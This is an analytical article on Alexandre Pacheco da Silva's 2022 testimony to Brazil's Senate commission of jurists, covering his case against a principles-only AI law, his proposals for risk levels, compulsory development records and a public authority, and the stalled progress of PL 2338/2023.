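# Alexandre Pacheco da Silva on principles and risk in Brazil's AI regulation

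## Pacheco da Silva and Brazil's search for an AI law

Alexandre Pacheco da Silva is a Brazilian law professor who told a Senate hearing on 12 May 2022 that a law on artificial intelligence made up mainly of principles would not work. He teaches at FGV Direito SP, the São Paulo law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, and coordinates its Center for Teaching and Research in Innovation (CEPI in Portuguese). Brazil had no general AI law when he spoke and still had none in late November 2026, although each house of its Congress had by then passed its own AI bill.

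The two bills differ on the point Pacheco da Silva raised, which is how much to specify in an AI law itself and how much to leave to companies, courts and regulators. The Chamber of Deputies specified fairly little in its bill, and the Senate later specified a good deal more. He spoke in the period between the two bills, to the experts whom the Senate had asked for a new draft.

### His training and public record

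Pacheco da Silva's faculty page at FGV São Paulo Law School, *Alexandre Pacheco da Silva*, lists a law degree and a master's in law and development, both from FGV, and a doctorate in scientific and technological policy from the State University of Campinas. He has taught at the school since 2012 and founded two laboratories there, Labtech and the Laboratory of New Technology Companies. His courses cover digital law, data protection, technology contracts, intellectual property, entertainment contracts, entrepreneurship and the financing of start-ups. Much of this work concerns young companies and their finances, an interest he also showed in his testimony when he considered what a start-up would and would not spend money on.

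Pacheco da Silva's public record on AI regulation is short. The main item is his testimony, a prepared statement and a brief reply in the closing round of discussion, which is recorded word for word in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The other is a joint paper by CEPI and IP.rec, a law and technology research institute in Recife. He was copied on that paper, but that does not make him an author, so its positions are those of the two institutes.

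A news search for his name found no articles, interviews or talks by him on AI regulation from 2023 to 2026. Such a search can easily miss academic papers and conference talks, so he may well have said more. Still, any assessment of his views today rests mostly on remarks he made one morning, half a year before ChatGPT was released.

### Principles-based and risk-based regulation

A principles-based law states general aims, such as transparency and non-discrimination, and leaves the means largely to companies and existing regulators. Under such a law, a company that uses software to sort job applications must not discriminate and must be open about its use of the software. The company decides whether to test the software on past applications from men and women, hire an outside auditor, or put a paragraph on its website, though a court or regulator may later disagree with its choice. Diogo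 Cortiz of the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, who spoke on the same panel as Pacheco da Silva, described principles as a guide that gives direction without settling exactly what anyone has to do.

Such a law leaves plenty of room for self-regulation, meaning rules that companies or industry bodies write and enforce for themselves. This can be attractive because the people who build a system usually know more about it than a legislator does, and they can change their methods without waiting for Congress.

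A risk-based law sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and sets heavier duties for the higher levels. A streaming service's film suggestions might sit at the bottom with next to no duties, since a bad suggestion only wastes someone's evening. Software that sorts job applications would probably sit higher, because its mistakes can deprive people of a living. Its maker might have to test it for bias, keep records of the tests and let a person review the results. The top level is for uses that lawmakers want to ban. Someone has to decide which systems belong at each level and update those decisions as the technology changes, so proposals of this type tend to include a regulator.

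A law can combine the two models by opening with a list of principles and then attaching duties to each level of risk. Judges can then use the principles to interpret the duties, and companies have specific requirements to follow. Pacheco da Silva also wanted principles in the law, and objected only to a law that consisted mainly of them. The disagreement in Brazil has therefore been about how many concrete obligations a general AI law should contain and who should write the rest.

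### From the Chamber's bill to the commission of jurists

A Brazilian bill, or *projeto de lei* (PL), must pass both the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate. If the second house changes the text, the bill goes back to the first. This rule explains much of what has happened to AI legislation since 2021.

On 29 September 2021 the Chamber passed PL 21/2020, a principles-based bill, and sent it to the Senate, which already had two AI bills, PL 5.051/2019 and PL 872/2021. The Senate turned to outside experts instead of voting on any of the three. Its president set up a commission of jurists on 17 February 2022, according to the commission's final report (Senado Federal, *Relatório Final*, 2022). The commission was to draft a single text that could replace all three bills. The draft would have no force until a senator filed it and Congress passed it.

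The commission had 18 members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes, its rapporteur, was responsible for the text. Data protection lawyers were prominent in the group, including Bruno Bioni; Miriam Wimmer, then a director of Brazil's data protection authority (the ANPD); and Danilo Doneda. Doneda died before the work was finished, and his colleagues dedicated the report to his memory. Claudia Lima Marques brought expertise in consumer law. Juliano Maranhão, another law professor, moderated the panel on which Pacheco da Silva appeared.

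The commission was made up of jurists, and some witnesses thought this a weakness. Nina da Hora, a computer scientist on Pacheco da Silva's panel, said she did not mean to belittle the jurists, but she wanted people from other fields and walks of life to be more involved in the discussion. Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group based in Chile, asked that same morning for a longer deadline so that the commission could hear from more people. The public hearings partly met this concern by bringing in academics, companies and civil society groups, but the lawyers still did the drafting.

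The hearing of 12 May 2022 ran from shortly after 9 a.m. until nearly 4 p.m., with 13 scheduled speakers. The first panel dealt with bias and discrimination, and the last with the rights of people who face an automated decision, such as the right to ask a human to step in. Pacheco da Silva spoke by video link on the middle panel, which covered what makes an AI system trustworthy: security, accuracy, transparency, traceability and monitoring. Besides Cortiz and da Hora, the panel included Fernanda Viégas of Google and Rodolfo Avelino of Insper, a São Paulo business school.

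Pacheco da Silva chose to discuss the conflict between transparency and trade secrets. A person disadvantaged by an automated decision needs to know something about how the system works, but the developer has a legitimate interest in keeping its design from competitors. This problem led him to reject a law made up mainly of principles and to propose risk levels, compulsory records and a public authority instead.

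The commission followed its hearings with an international seminar in June 2022. It also took written contributions and commissioned a good deal of comparative research. The final report has entries on AI regulators in 31 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The covering letter presenting the draft to the president of the Senate is dated 6 December 2022. The whole document runs to more than 890 pages, about 300 of them written contributions.

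The size of that record is a reason for caution about Pacheco da Silva's influence. The Senado Federal report has separate headings for risk-based regulation, a regulatory authority and self-regulation, and repeats them for the hearings, the seminar and the written contributions. Many people were answering the same questions he was. Where the commission's draft agrees with him, the agreement shows that his ideas were in the mainstream of the debate, but not that he put them there.

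In the covering letter, the jurists said they aimed to reconcile a risk-based approach with a rights-based one. A rights-based model starts from the person affected by a system and defines what that person may demand, such as an explanation or a chance to contest the result. The jurists based both approaches on a set of principles. They also denied that Brazil had to choose between protecting people and encouraging innovation, arguing that clear rules and a known supervisor would give companies the legal certainty they need to invest. This directly answered the usual argument for a lighter law, though nobody had yet tested it in Brazil.

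### PL 2338/2023 and the wait in the Chamber

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed the commission's draft in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023. (He and Pacheco da Silva are different people.) A temporary Senate committee reworked the text, and the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, still as a risk-based bill. It then went to the Chamber, which had passed a principles-based bill a little over three years earlier.

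The Chamber handed the bill to a special committee in 2025, with the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, responsible for writing an opinion on the Senate's text and proposing any changes. The bill came close to a vote in June 2026, but on 9 June the president of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports that he did so because Ribeiro's report was incomplete, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and the deputies still had to talk to the Senate. Those talks matter because if the Chamber rewrites the bill without an understanding with the senators, they can restore their own version when it comes back to them.

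The vote was first delayed by a week, but by mid-July Congress had put it off until after the October elections, the business news site Startupi reported in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Startupi described companies as stuck in a regulatory vacuum, even as they had to meet strict and immediate demands from Brazil's electoral court for the 2026 campaign. "Vacuum" slightly overstates the problem, because Article 20 of Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, already covers the review of automated decisions, and consumer and anti-discrimination law still apply when a computer is involved. But companies lack a general statute specifying which AI systems call for which precautions.

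On 1 October 2026 the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber attaches proposals on related subjects to handle them together. Members of Congress had also started on narrower AI bills, including PL 846/2026 on governance of AI in the public sector.

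The elections did not break the deadlock. In *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, published on 23 November, the columnist Matheus Leitão (2026) described the bill as stalled and blamed a group of deputies aligned with the large technology companies. According to Leitão, the companies plan to delay the vote for as long as possible and, once delay fails, to strip down the text and leave the contested matters, including the classification of systems by risk, to later regulation. This is a columnist's interpretation of other people's motives, and Motta's reasons in June were more mundane. If Leitão is right, Brazil could pass the bill that the commission inspired with much of the detail removed, which would bring it closer to the sort of law that Pacheco da Silva had warned against.

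Leitão said the same deputies were also holding up a bill on competition in digital markets. The Chamber has since approved that bill, and Motta celebrated the approval on 3 December, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. So the group's power to delay has limits. The two bills are not fully comparable, however, because the government itself had sent the markets bill to Congress and the Chamber had voted in March to treat it as urgent.

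Congress may have less time to pass an AI law than it appears. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won re-election promising to regulate the big technology companies, but a more right-wing Congress takes office in February 2027. Fleck and Martins (2026), in *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?*, expect it to be extremely hard to pass any technology regulation after that. The Bolsonaro family's Liberal Party, which frequently opposes such rules, will be the largest force in Congress, with 121 of the 513 deputies and 28 of the 81 senators. Fleck and Martins think this is enough for the party to compete for the presidency of both houses, which would let it control which bills reach the floor. Even if the present Chamber passes an amended AI bill in its last weeks, the new Senate may have to vote on the changes.

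## Why he thought principles were not enough

Pacheco da Silva criticised bills that consist "predominantly" of principles. He did not name PL 21/2020, but it was the obvious target, since the commission he was addressing had the job of replacing it. There were serious arguments for the bill, and it contained rather more than principles.

### The Chamber's bill and the case for it

Arguments for a light law usually start from how new the technology is. A unit of the Economy Ministry made this argument to the commission a month after the hearing, in *Sugestões para a Consulta realizada pela Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal* (2022). It pointed out that the internet grew for decades with little regulation, and that more detailed rules became common only once people could see its good and bad effects. For the same reason, it considered very detailed AI rules premature, though it welcomed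 agreement on principles and guidelines. It also worried that Brazil was already behind. In a study of machinery with built-in AI, residents had filed only 10% of the patent applications, and six of the ten most active resident applicants were public universities or teaching institutions.

On cost, the ministry cited an estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that the European Union's proposed AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years (the ministry wrote dollars) and cut investment in AI by about a fifth. The estimate is a poor guide to costs in Brazil, because it was a forecast about a European draft by an organisation that considered that draft the most restrictive AI regulation in the world. It is harder to dismiss the simpler point that paperwork has a fixed cost, which is a heavier burden for a company with ten employees than for a bank. Under PL 21/2020, the safety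 measures expected of a company had to be reasonable, available at the time and economically viable.

Supporters also wanted to leave supervision to each sector's regulators, who already know what can go wrong in a hospital, for example, or with a loan. In *Regulação de IA no Brasil*, a set of slides for the Chamber's discussion of the bill, the lawyer Corrêa (2021) asked whether a law covering every sector made sense at all. Corrêa also warned that regulators who fear a new technology hold back innovation, and that those who react to incidents tend to respond too harshly.

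Luisa Canziani, the Chamber's rapporteur for PL 21/2020, told her colleagues that the bill took risk-based management from the European Union and concepts of AI from the OECD, and that failing to pass it would hold back investment. Only one party, PSOL, voted against it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha*. PSOL complained of too little discussion and too few hearings. In 2025, while presiding over the Chamber's work on the Senate's bill, Canziani again warned against a law that would make innovation unviable, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado*.

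Câmara dos Deputados' *Estabelece fundamentos, princípios e diretrizes para o desenvolvimento e a aplicação* (2023) gives the final text of PL 21/2020, which has only ten articles. The principles include human dignity, non-discrimination, transparency and safety. The wording on bias is weak, because the deputies only recommended that developers and operators try to identify and reduce biases that break existing law. They were firmer on transparency. People would have a right to know when they were dealing directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and who was responsible for it. If the system posed a relevant risk to fundamental rights, they could also learn the general criteria behind it, subject to trade and industrial secrets.

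Codes of conduct could also count as signs that a company was complying with the law, and sector regulators would recognise self-regulatory institutions. Companies were supposed to document how they managed AI systems internally, but the deputies listed this among the principles and did not specify what the documents should contain.

The bill does deal with risk, so its contrast with risk-based regulation is easy to exaggerate. Public bodies would have to keep any intervention in proportion to a system's concrete risks and their likelihood. They would weigh those risks against the system's benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI, a comparison that Corrêa had recommended. In high-risk cases they could ask a company about its safety measures. But the deputies did not list high-risk uses or ban any use of AI. Regulators could write specific rules only when "absolutely necessary",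 and only after a public consultation and a study of the likely effects. The Chamber also rejected a Workers' Party amendment that would have required a prior impact study for high-risk AI, with a public report. That vote probably shows more clearly than any of the principles how little the majority wanted to require in advance.

The deputies made fault-based liability the default for future rules, so a victim would normally have to show that the company had done something wrong. Judges would consider whether the company had made reasonable efforts to comply. In consumer cases, however, a company would owe compensation for its share of the harm whether or not it was at fault. The bill contains no penalties of its own and creates no new authority.

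Pinheiro (2024), a legislative consultant at the Chamber, defends the bill more fully in *A regulação pela ética e a proposta de marco legal*. Pinheiro sees the bill as a sound mixture of ethics that companies adopt for themselves, self-regulation with state recognition, and ordinary regulation by sector bodies. However, the mixture leans towards self-regulation. In the bill's justification, which Pinheiro quotes, its proponents called self-regulation a more suitable path than "the mere external imposition of norms by the State".

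### From unfair decisions to missing incentives

Pacheco da Silva began his own argument with the concrete harms that unfair automated decisions can cause people. In the transcript published by Senado Federal, he lists lost opportunities, unequal distribution of resources, the reinforcement of negative stereotypes, lower self-esteem among people exposed to offensive content, and the under-representation of some groups.

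Pacheco da Silva distinguished two kinds of transparency to explain why the victims struggle to find out how a system reached its decision. One concerns the data that go into a system, and the other concerns how a model draws conclusions from them. He thought companies had not much resisted transparency about data, though practice was still far from ideal. Transparency about how a model draws conclusions was harder, partly because researchers still lacked the tools to explain some models and partly because the law protects trade secrets, a protection he accepted as entirely fair.

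He wanted a law that would get developers to use tools for detecting social bias without making them reveal their secrets. He did not believe a law made up mainly of principles could do this. He argued that principles are too abstract and general to lead developers to invest in bias detection as quickly as society now expects.

He thought company size also mattered. Large companies might feel some pressure to pay for such tools, while start-ups would have several reasons to spend the money on improving their products instead. In the official transcript, the pressure on large companies comes from "custos habitacionais", or housing costs. This is apparently a slip for "reputacionais" (reputational), since housing costs make no sense in the passage. The same phrase appears a little later, when he turns to self-regulation.

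There he said that he did not see significant reputational harm across the whole market, and so did not expect companies everywhere to invest heavily without being required to. He therefore opposed relying exclusively on self-regulation. He still saw value in voluntary work, and praised several projects, including AI Fairness 360, from the private sector, and the Singapore government's model for AI governance. He also thought that a public body could validate measures that companies had already tried successfully. He considered principles fundamental, but thought they could not by themselves bring about the practical choices that make unfair results less likely.

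His claim about start-ups is plausible. Suppose a small company sells software for sorting job applications and has enough money to last six months. Its customers are employers, who want the software to be fast and cheap. If it wrongly rejects older applicants, the applicants bear the loss, and most of them will never learn why they heard nothing. A month of testing for bias would cost the company a good deal and might bring in no extra sales. A cautious employer could insist on tests before buying, but that only helps if employers are worried about bias themselves.

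The argument is weaker as an account of principles in general. Pacheco da Silva blamed their abstractness, but companies might well do the testing if a vague duty carried heavy fines, and might not if a precise duty went unenforced. Data Privacy Brasil (2021), a data protection organisation founded by the commission member Bruno Bioni, combined the two points when it complained that the original version of PL 21/2020 relied so heavily on principles that it would lack the coercive force people expect of a law. The Chamber later changed the text, but the version it passed still has no penalties, so much of the complaint still applies.

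Data Privacy Brasil also wanted principles. It thought they could guide companies and give the public something to appeal to while institutions matured enough to define more specific duties. This is a fair argument for principles as a first stage, but it gives less support to a bill that lets regulators add specific rules only when absolutely necessary.

PL 21/2020 did create an incentive through liability. A company that might have to compensate consumers regardless of fault has a reason to look for defects before they do. Where liability depends on fault, the company has a reason to gather proof that it made reasonable efforts. Pacheco da Silva also saw the use of this, and wanted the law to let developers reduce their liability by documenting what they had done to prevent unfair results. But the rejected applicant in the example is probably not a consumer of the software, and would therefore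 have to prove fault. To do that, the applicant would first have to suspect the software and then find out how it worked, which trade secrecy makes difficult. His point about secrecy therefore strengthens his point about incentives in a way he did not spell out, because if few victims can prove their case, few companies will spend much money to avoid being sued.

### Evidence on what companies do voluntarily

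Pacheco da Silva gave no figures on how many companies tested their systems for bias. He cited one study, a 2020 paper on AI fairness checklists by Michael Madaio, Luke Stark, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research. He used it as a source for the kinds of unfair results that AI systems can produce, and did not claim that it measured incentives.

According to the summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Madaio and colleagues interviewed practitioners and worked with them over repeated rounds to design a checklist. They wanted to know how practitioners were finding and reducing fairness problems, what they hoped for or feared from checklists, and how they imagined using them in their organisations. The researchers remarked that many statements of AI ethics were too abstract to apply easily, and recognised that a procedure cannot settle conflicts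 between values by itself.

This supports part of his case. If practitioners cannot easily apply abstract statements in their daily work, a law full of such statements may leave them equally unsure what to do. But the research questions concern practitioners' methods and wishes, so the study cannot show whether a legal duty would make companies spend more on bias testing, or whether start-ups would spend less than large companies. The remark about procedures is also a mild warning for Pacheco da Silva, since compulsory records are a procedure too.

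Fernanda Viégas of Google, a fellow panellist, said that people passed models and datasets from project to project with almost no documentation of their biases and limits, and that regulation could help a great deal with this. Google already had a voluntary format for such documentation, called Model Cards. Cortiz, also on the panel, thought that developers were "more or less" beginning to use ethical indicators when building and training systems. He gave much of the credit to academic conferences, which had started asking researchers to state ethical limits or validate their work when they submitted papers. A start-up that never submits papers would not feel that pressure. Both accounts are expert impressions, not based on a count of companies, but they fit Pacheco da Silva's view that voluntary effort was patchy.

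Even Pinheiro, who defends PL 21/2020, agrees with Pacheco da Silva that voluntary ethics is insufficient, though they disagree about whether the bill adds enough to it. Pinheiro accepts that competition can discourage companies from developing AI responsibly, which is a collective action problem. In Pinheiro's view, self-regulation works where an industry has settled norms and well-tested methods, as Brazilian advertising does with its self-regulatory council, CONAR, but AI generally lacks both. Pinheiro also cites a comparison of 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Nearly all of them imply that technical solutions exist for the problems they describe, but only two discuss those solutions in any detail.

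Much would have depended on how sector regulators used the powers the bill gave them. They could have set duties, perhaps including a duty to test for bias in hiring or lending. Pinheiro counts this as real state intervention. But the Economy Ministry's unit, although it disliked detailed rules, warned that leaving everything to separate regulators could produce conflicting decisions. For example, a traffic authority might approve an AI application for self-driving cars on safety grounds while an environmental agency objected to its effect on emissions. A company whose product fell between two sectors might also hear from neither regulator for years.

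### The exchange with Diogo Cortiz

The most direct challenge to Pacheco da Silva's position came from Cortiz, who was not particularly attached to PL 21/2020. Cortiz regards AI as a field of knowledge that produces many different tools. Face recognition and machine translation use different techniques, and a measure of bias that works well for images may work badly for language. The risks also differ, since an error in a system that handles migration cases matters far more than one in a football video game. He compared this to energy, where anyone may put solar panels on a roof but nobody may enrich uranium at home.

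Juliano Maranhão, the moderator, asked him whether general standards for AI, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, were then a waste of effort. Cortiz replied in the closing round that a general framework would have to be broad and might end up much like the principles that companies and international organisations already publish. If legislators made it very specific, they could require something that is easy in computer vision but impossible in language processing, and so block the technology altogether. As an extreme example, he gave a technical standard that fixes the number of electrical sockets per square metre.

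Pacheco da Silva agreed with Cortiz that a general framework needed principles, but he also wanted concrete rules that would tell companies which types of information to collect. Some of these rules could be the same in every sector, he argued, and a public authority could define others for particular sectors. He gave the LGPD as an example of what happens without such rules. Under Article 20, the ANPD can audit automated decisions, but in his reading companies do not have to disclose whether they tested the system or did anything to reduce bias. Auditors might therefore find quite different documents at each company, or nothing useful.

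A duty to record which tests a company ran, on what data and with what results is a good answer to the objection about techniques. The maker of a translation tool and the maker of a face recognition system can both comply while using entirely different tests. If legislators instead require a particular test for bias, they will sooner or later choose one that does not suit somebody's system. Cortiz's socket standard prescribes how to build something, while Pacheco da Silva was asking for something closer to a record of how it was built.

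He was less convincing when he said that standard records would make companies comparable. If two systems need different measures of bias, as Cortiz maintained, putting the results under the same headings will not show which system is fairer. The records could still have more modest benefits, since an auditor could compare how much care each company had taken, and two companies with similar products could learn from each other's results. He also did not say whether the maker of Cortiz's football game would have to keep the same records as the maker of the migration system, which matters a good deal to the small companies that supporters of PL 21/2020 wanted to spare.

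The reply also leaves a gap in the argument about incentives. Pacheco da Silva had rejected principles because they would not get companies to pay for bias detection, but a duty to collect information does not oblige them to pay for bias detection either. A start-up that had run no tests could comply by recording that it had run none. It would then have no efforts to cite if someone sued, but how much this worried the start-up would depend on how often regulators or judges asked to see such records.

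## What he proposed: risk levels, compulsory records and a public authority

Pacheco da Silva asked for a law that would at least set up an authority to define levels of risk, oblige companies to keep internal records of how they built and tested their systems, and encourage them to create bodies such as ethics committees. He spent most of his time on the records, because he hoped they would let an investigator understand an unfair decision without exposing the developer's trade secrets.

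### An authority to define the levels

The authority would decide how to identify and grade the risks of AI systems. One level would be unacceptable risk. In the Senado Federal transcript, he said that some systems may not be ready to enter the market because of their characteristics, but he gave no examples. "Not ready" could mean that lawmakers should ban a use, or only that the developer has more work to do. More testing may fix a system that makes too many mistakes, but it will not help if the system's purpose is objectionable.

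In his prepared statement, he said the authority did not have to be public, though he saw several advantages in a public one. By the closing round, he was calling a public authority fundamental. He worried that without common parameters, nobody could compare different companies' measures or build indicators that society could use.

Congress would create the authority and leave it to decide which systems belong at which risk level. When the law passed, a company might therefore not know how its product would be classified. Pacheco da Silva had complained that principles were too abstract to guide developers, and his own law could at first have a similar problem, although the authority would be responsible for solving it.

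Maranhão, the moderator, asked whether one classification of risks could cover every type of application, or whether medicine, telecommunications and education each needed their own. Pacheco da Silva did not say whether the risk levels should be general or sectoral. He spoke instead about his common core of records, which would cover matters such as a system's architecture and leave room for additions by sector. A hospital, for example, might also have to record how a diagnostic tool performs on different scanners, which would be irrelevant to a bank. He thought the common core would help to show which good practices work everywhere and which belong to one sector.

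### What companies would have to record

Companies would document how they built a system: the models they used, the training, the tests, the performance measures and the user trials. They would also document where the data came from, how well the data represented the people concerned and covered vulnerable groups, and what measures they took against bias. He called these documents internal reports of restricted circulation and left their format and level of detail open to discussion.

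He wanted the records partly for later legal disputes. A decision may seem unfair to the person it affects, but a judge or regulator needs evidence of how the system worked at the time to establish whether it was unlawful. The records would also supply proof that a company had taken care, for example by running tests or improving its dataset, and he wanted the law to reward such proof with reduced liability.

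That reward would add little where a victim has to prove fault, since evidence of care is already a good defence. Where a company owes compensation regardless of fault, care makes no difference unless Congress provides otherwise. He did not say which rule he had in mind, or whether care would reduce compensation, fines or both.

Records can also hurt the company that keeps them. If a start-up tests its product, finds a bias and sells the product anyway, it has documented its own fault. A cautious lawyer might advise it to run fewer tests, which is the opposite of what Pacheco da Silva wanted. The promised reduction in liability would have to be large enough to outweigh that risk.

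He expected internal committees to help keep the records accurate. He modelled them on health care, where ethics committees already oversee research and other committees review patients' records to investigate errors. In a technology company, such a committee could help to choose measures against bias, write internal policies, promote diverse teams and check the quality of the records. He asked for incentives to create these committees but did not specify any. A lender with eight employees would struggle to find members who had not worked on the product. FGV's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence in companies are central themes*, which announces a two-day event, mentions a framework from his centre, CEPI, for creating ethics committees to evaluate AI projects.

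### What Article 20 of the LGPD already covers

Under Article 20 of the LGPD, a person can ask for a review of a decision that a company made solely by automated processing of personal data, if the decision affects that person's interests. The article expressly includes credit decisions. The official text in Presidência da República's *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (2018) shows that the article originally required a human being to do the review. Congress later removed that requirement, so a company can argue that software may do the review.

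Paragraph 1 entitles the person to clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to trade and industrial secrets. If the company withholds the information because of those secrets, paragraph 2 allows, but does not require, the ANPD to audit the processing for discriminatory aspects. A company might also avoid the audit by giving a bland answer instead of refusing, since paragraph 2 applies only when the company has relied on secrecy.

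Maranhão asked Pacheco da Silva whether an AI law should go beyond paragraph 1, which only sets explanation against secrecy. Pacheco da Silva replied that an audit under paragraph 2 cannot include test records that nobody has collected.

He was right about Article 20, but the rest of the LGPD is a little better than he suggested. Companies must record their processing of personal data, and the ANPD can order an impact report that includes their measures to reduce risk. However, the article on processing records contains nothing about tests for bias, and a company might write the impact report only after a complaint, when the engineers may have left and the old software may no longer exist.

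The LGPD also gives companies some reason to keep evidence. A judge can shift the burden of proof to the company when a plausible claim would be too hard for the other side to prove. When the ANPD sets a fine, it considers the company's good faith and any internal procedures the company can show it used to limit harm. The law caps a simple fine at 2% of the company's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per infringement. His idea of rewarding proof of care therefore had a precedent in Brazilian law, at least for fines.

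Nearly three years after the hearing, the ANPD was still preparing rules on Article 20. Its technical note, ANPD (2025), summarised responses to a public consultation from 124 participants, half of them private individuals. They disagreed about what counts as a trade secret. Some wanted to include a company's whole method of processing data, and some suggested audits to check claims of secrecy. They agreed more on documentation, and several wanted it to cover every stage from the first design until the company switches the system off, which is close to what Pacheco da Silva had asked for. Others told the ANPD to wait for Congress to decide on PL 2338/2023 before setting specific requirements for AI.

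### Two ways to protect trade secrets

Detailed records raise again the problem he started with, because a competitor could learn a lot from them. He described two possible arrangements. In the first, the company gives the authority everything about the system's architecture and data, and the authority promises to keep it confidential. In the second, the company gives only a general description of how the system works, but explains in much more detail what it did to prevent harm.

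Pacheco da Silva preferred limited disclosure because of the danger of leaks. He did not think a promise of confidentiality from a public or private authority would be enough to prevent the damage they could do. He gave no example of such a leak, and one could object that tax offices and central banks already hold many business secrets. Still, an authority cannot leak designs it never received, and an archive of designs from every AI company in Brazil would attract thieves.

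Limited disclosure has a weakness because a company can describe precautions only against dangers it has thought of. If a harmful decision has another cause, the detailed part of the record may not mention it, and the general part may be too vague to reveal it. Pacheco da Silva accepted that some information about the system itself could help explain a bad decision. He did not say who would choose that information, or whether the authority could demand more after a complaint.

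Describing a precaution can also reveal part of the design. A company that reports removing postcodes from its model because they stood in for race tells the authority something about how the model works. Limited disclosure would therefore reduce the risk to trade secrets but not remove it.

### A wrongly refused loan

Suppose a small lender uses software to score applicants and accepts anyone with at least 600 points. The software takes income from payroll records and treats it as zero when it finds no record. A self-employed hairdresser who earns R$4,000 a month and has always paid her debts should score 640, but she scores 510 and the lender turns her down. Before launching the software, the lender had compared its results for men and women and found almost no difference, but it had never compared employees with self-employed people.

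With Article 20 alone, the hairdresser can ask for a review, but if the lender simply runs the software again, she will score 510 again. She can also ask about the criteria, and the lender might reply that it considers income and payment history, which would be true but wouldn't help her. If the lender refuses to answer because of trade secrets, the ANPD may send an auditor.

An auditor with access to the working software might well find the mistake by entering invented applicants, even without the records Pacheco da Silva wanted. But if the lender has since replaced the software, the auditor may find only a list of the personal data it processed and no record of any tests. Paragraph 2 also covers only discrimination, and it is unclear whether a mistake that harms self-employed people counts as discriminatory.

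Full disclosure would give the auditor the best chance of finding the rule for missing incomes. A good record would include the rule, so the auditor could find it even after the lender had changed its software. The search might take a while, because the rule could be one line in a very long document, and the auditor would need to know enough about software to see that it mattered.

With limited disclosure, the auditor would read a careful account of the comparison between men and women. The general description would mention income, but probably not what happens when it is missing. The auditor could see that nobody had checked the results for self-employed people, a useful clue that might count against the lender in court, but could not tell why the software had rejected the hairdresser. The lender might even get credit for tests that had nothing to do with her case.

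A compromise would avoid much of this. The lender could keep the complete record, send the authority the limited version, and let an auditor read the rest on its premises after a complaint. The designs would stay out of any central archive. Pacheco da Silva did not propose this, but it fits his description of the records as internal reports.

Small companies may not have a complete record to show. Rodolfo Avelino, who spoke just before Pacheco da Silva, expected small and medium-sized companies to depend on a few large providers for AI services, as they already did on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud computing. If the hairdresser's lender rents its scoring software, it may not know how the provider trained the model. Pacheco da Silva wanted both developers and users of AI systems to keep records, but he did not say which records each should keep.

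### The objections he left unanswered

Even the best internal record would do little to help the hairdresser directly, because she would not see it and might not understand it. Nina da Hora raised this problem right after his statement. She described a user who reads in an advertisement that face recognition is safer than a password, and then cannot open the app because it does not recognise her. Da Hora argued that this user needs an explanation, which documentation alone does not provide. She supported model cards, but thought people outside the field would not understand them.

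Fernanda Viégas had given an example from Google that supports this. Her colleagues could predict air fares accurately, but users did not trust the predictions. When the team told users that a price had a 75% chance of rising by $17 within five days, they found the numbers confusing and stressful. They began to use the feature only when the team showed them where the day's price stood within the usual range. The team had to find out what users needed to know, which was different from what the model produced.

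In the closing round, Pacheco da Silva quoted da Hora's remark that technology does not solve social problems, and suggested that AI might at least help people understand why some of those problems occur. He did not respond to her point about explaining systems to the public. The records he proposed could still help the public indirectly, through auditors and judges, but the hairdresser would have to wait for one of them to look into her case. If the lender had told her that it had no record of her income, she could have sent in her bank statements the same day.

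Viégas also wanted companies to share more freely what had worked and what had not. Pacheco da Silva hoped good practices would spread too, but companies cannot learn from reports with restricted circulation unless someone publishes the lessons. The authority could do that, though he did not propose it.

Avelino wanted an earlier check. He would classify systems by how critical they are and allow the sensitive ones into use only after they had passed an assessment. Public bodies would also need an assessment of a system before considering it in a tender. Jamila Venturini had similarly asked that morning for concrete guarantees that systems were safe and tested before they reached the market.

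Approval in advance could have helped the hairdresser more than any record. An assessor who tried one application without a payroll record would have found the mistake before it harmed anyone. But the lender would have had to wait for approval, and perhaps again after every update, so it makes sense that Avelino wanted advance approval only for sensitive systems.

Pacheco da Silva did not reply to this proposal either. His proposed level of "unacceptable risk" implies that someone will keep certain systems off the market, but he did not say who would check a system beforehand or whether developers would classify their own products. The records he proposed would be most useful after a decision had caused harm.

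### The joint paper by CEPI and IP.rec

Four weeks later, on 10 June 2022, IP.rec and CEPI FGV Direito SP sent the commission their *Contribuição Conjunta à Comissão de Juristas*. Its credits list Pacheco da Silva as one of CEPI's two coordinators, but not among the people who worked on the paper.

The institutes agreed with him that the law had to go beyond principles, and that companies should have to document their measures against risk at every stage of a system's life. They added a period for keeping the documents, suggesting at least two years, which the authorities could ask to extend. They took this idea from Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet. In the hairdresser's case, the rule would preserve evidence about the old software at first, but the evidence might no longer exist if she complained in the third year.

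IP.rec and CEPI FGV Direito SP went further than he had on ethics committees. They wanted the committees to be compulsory for organisations that mainly develop AI and for those whose AI-based decisions significantly affect people. Members would have to be culturally, ethnically and socially diverse, and could include outsiders. The hairdresser's lender would probably need a committee, because the institutes did not suggest exempting small companies.

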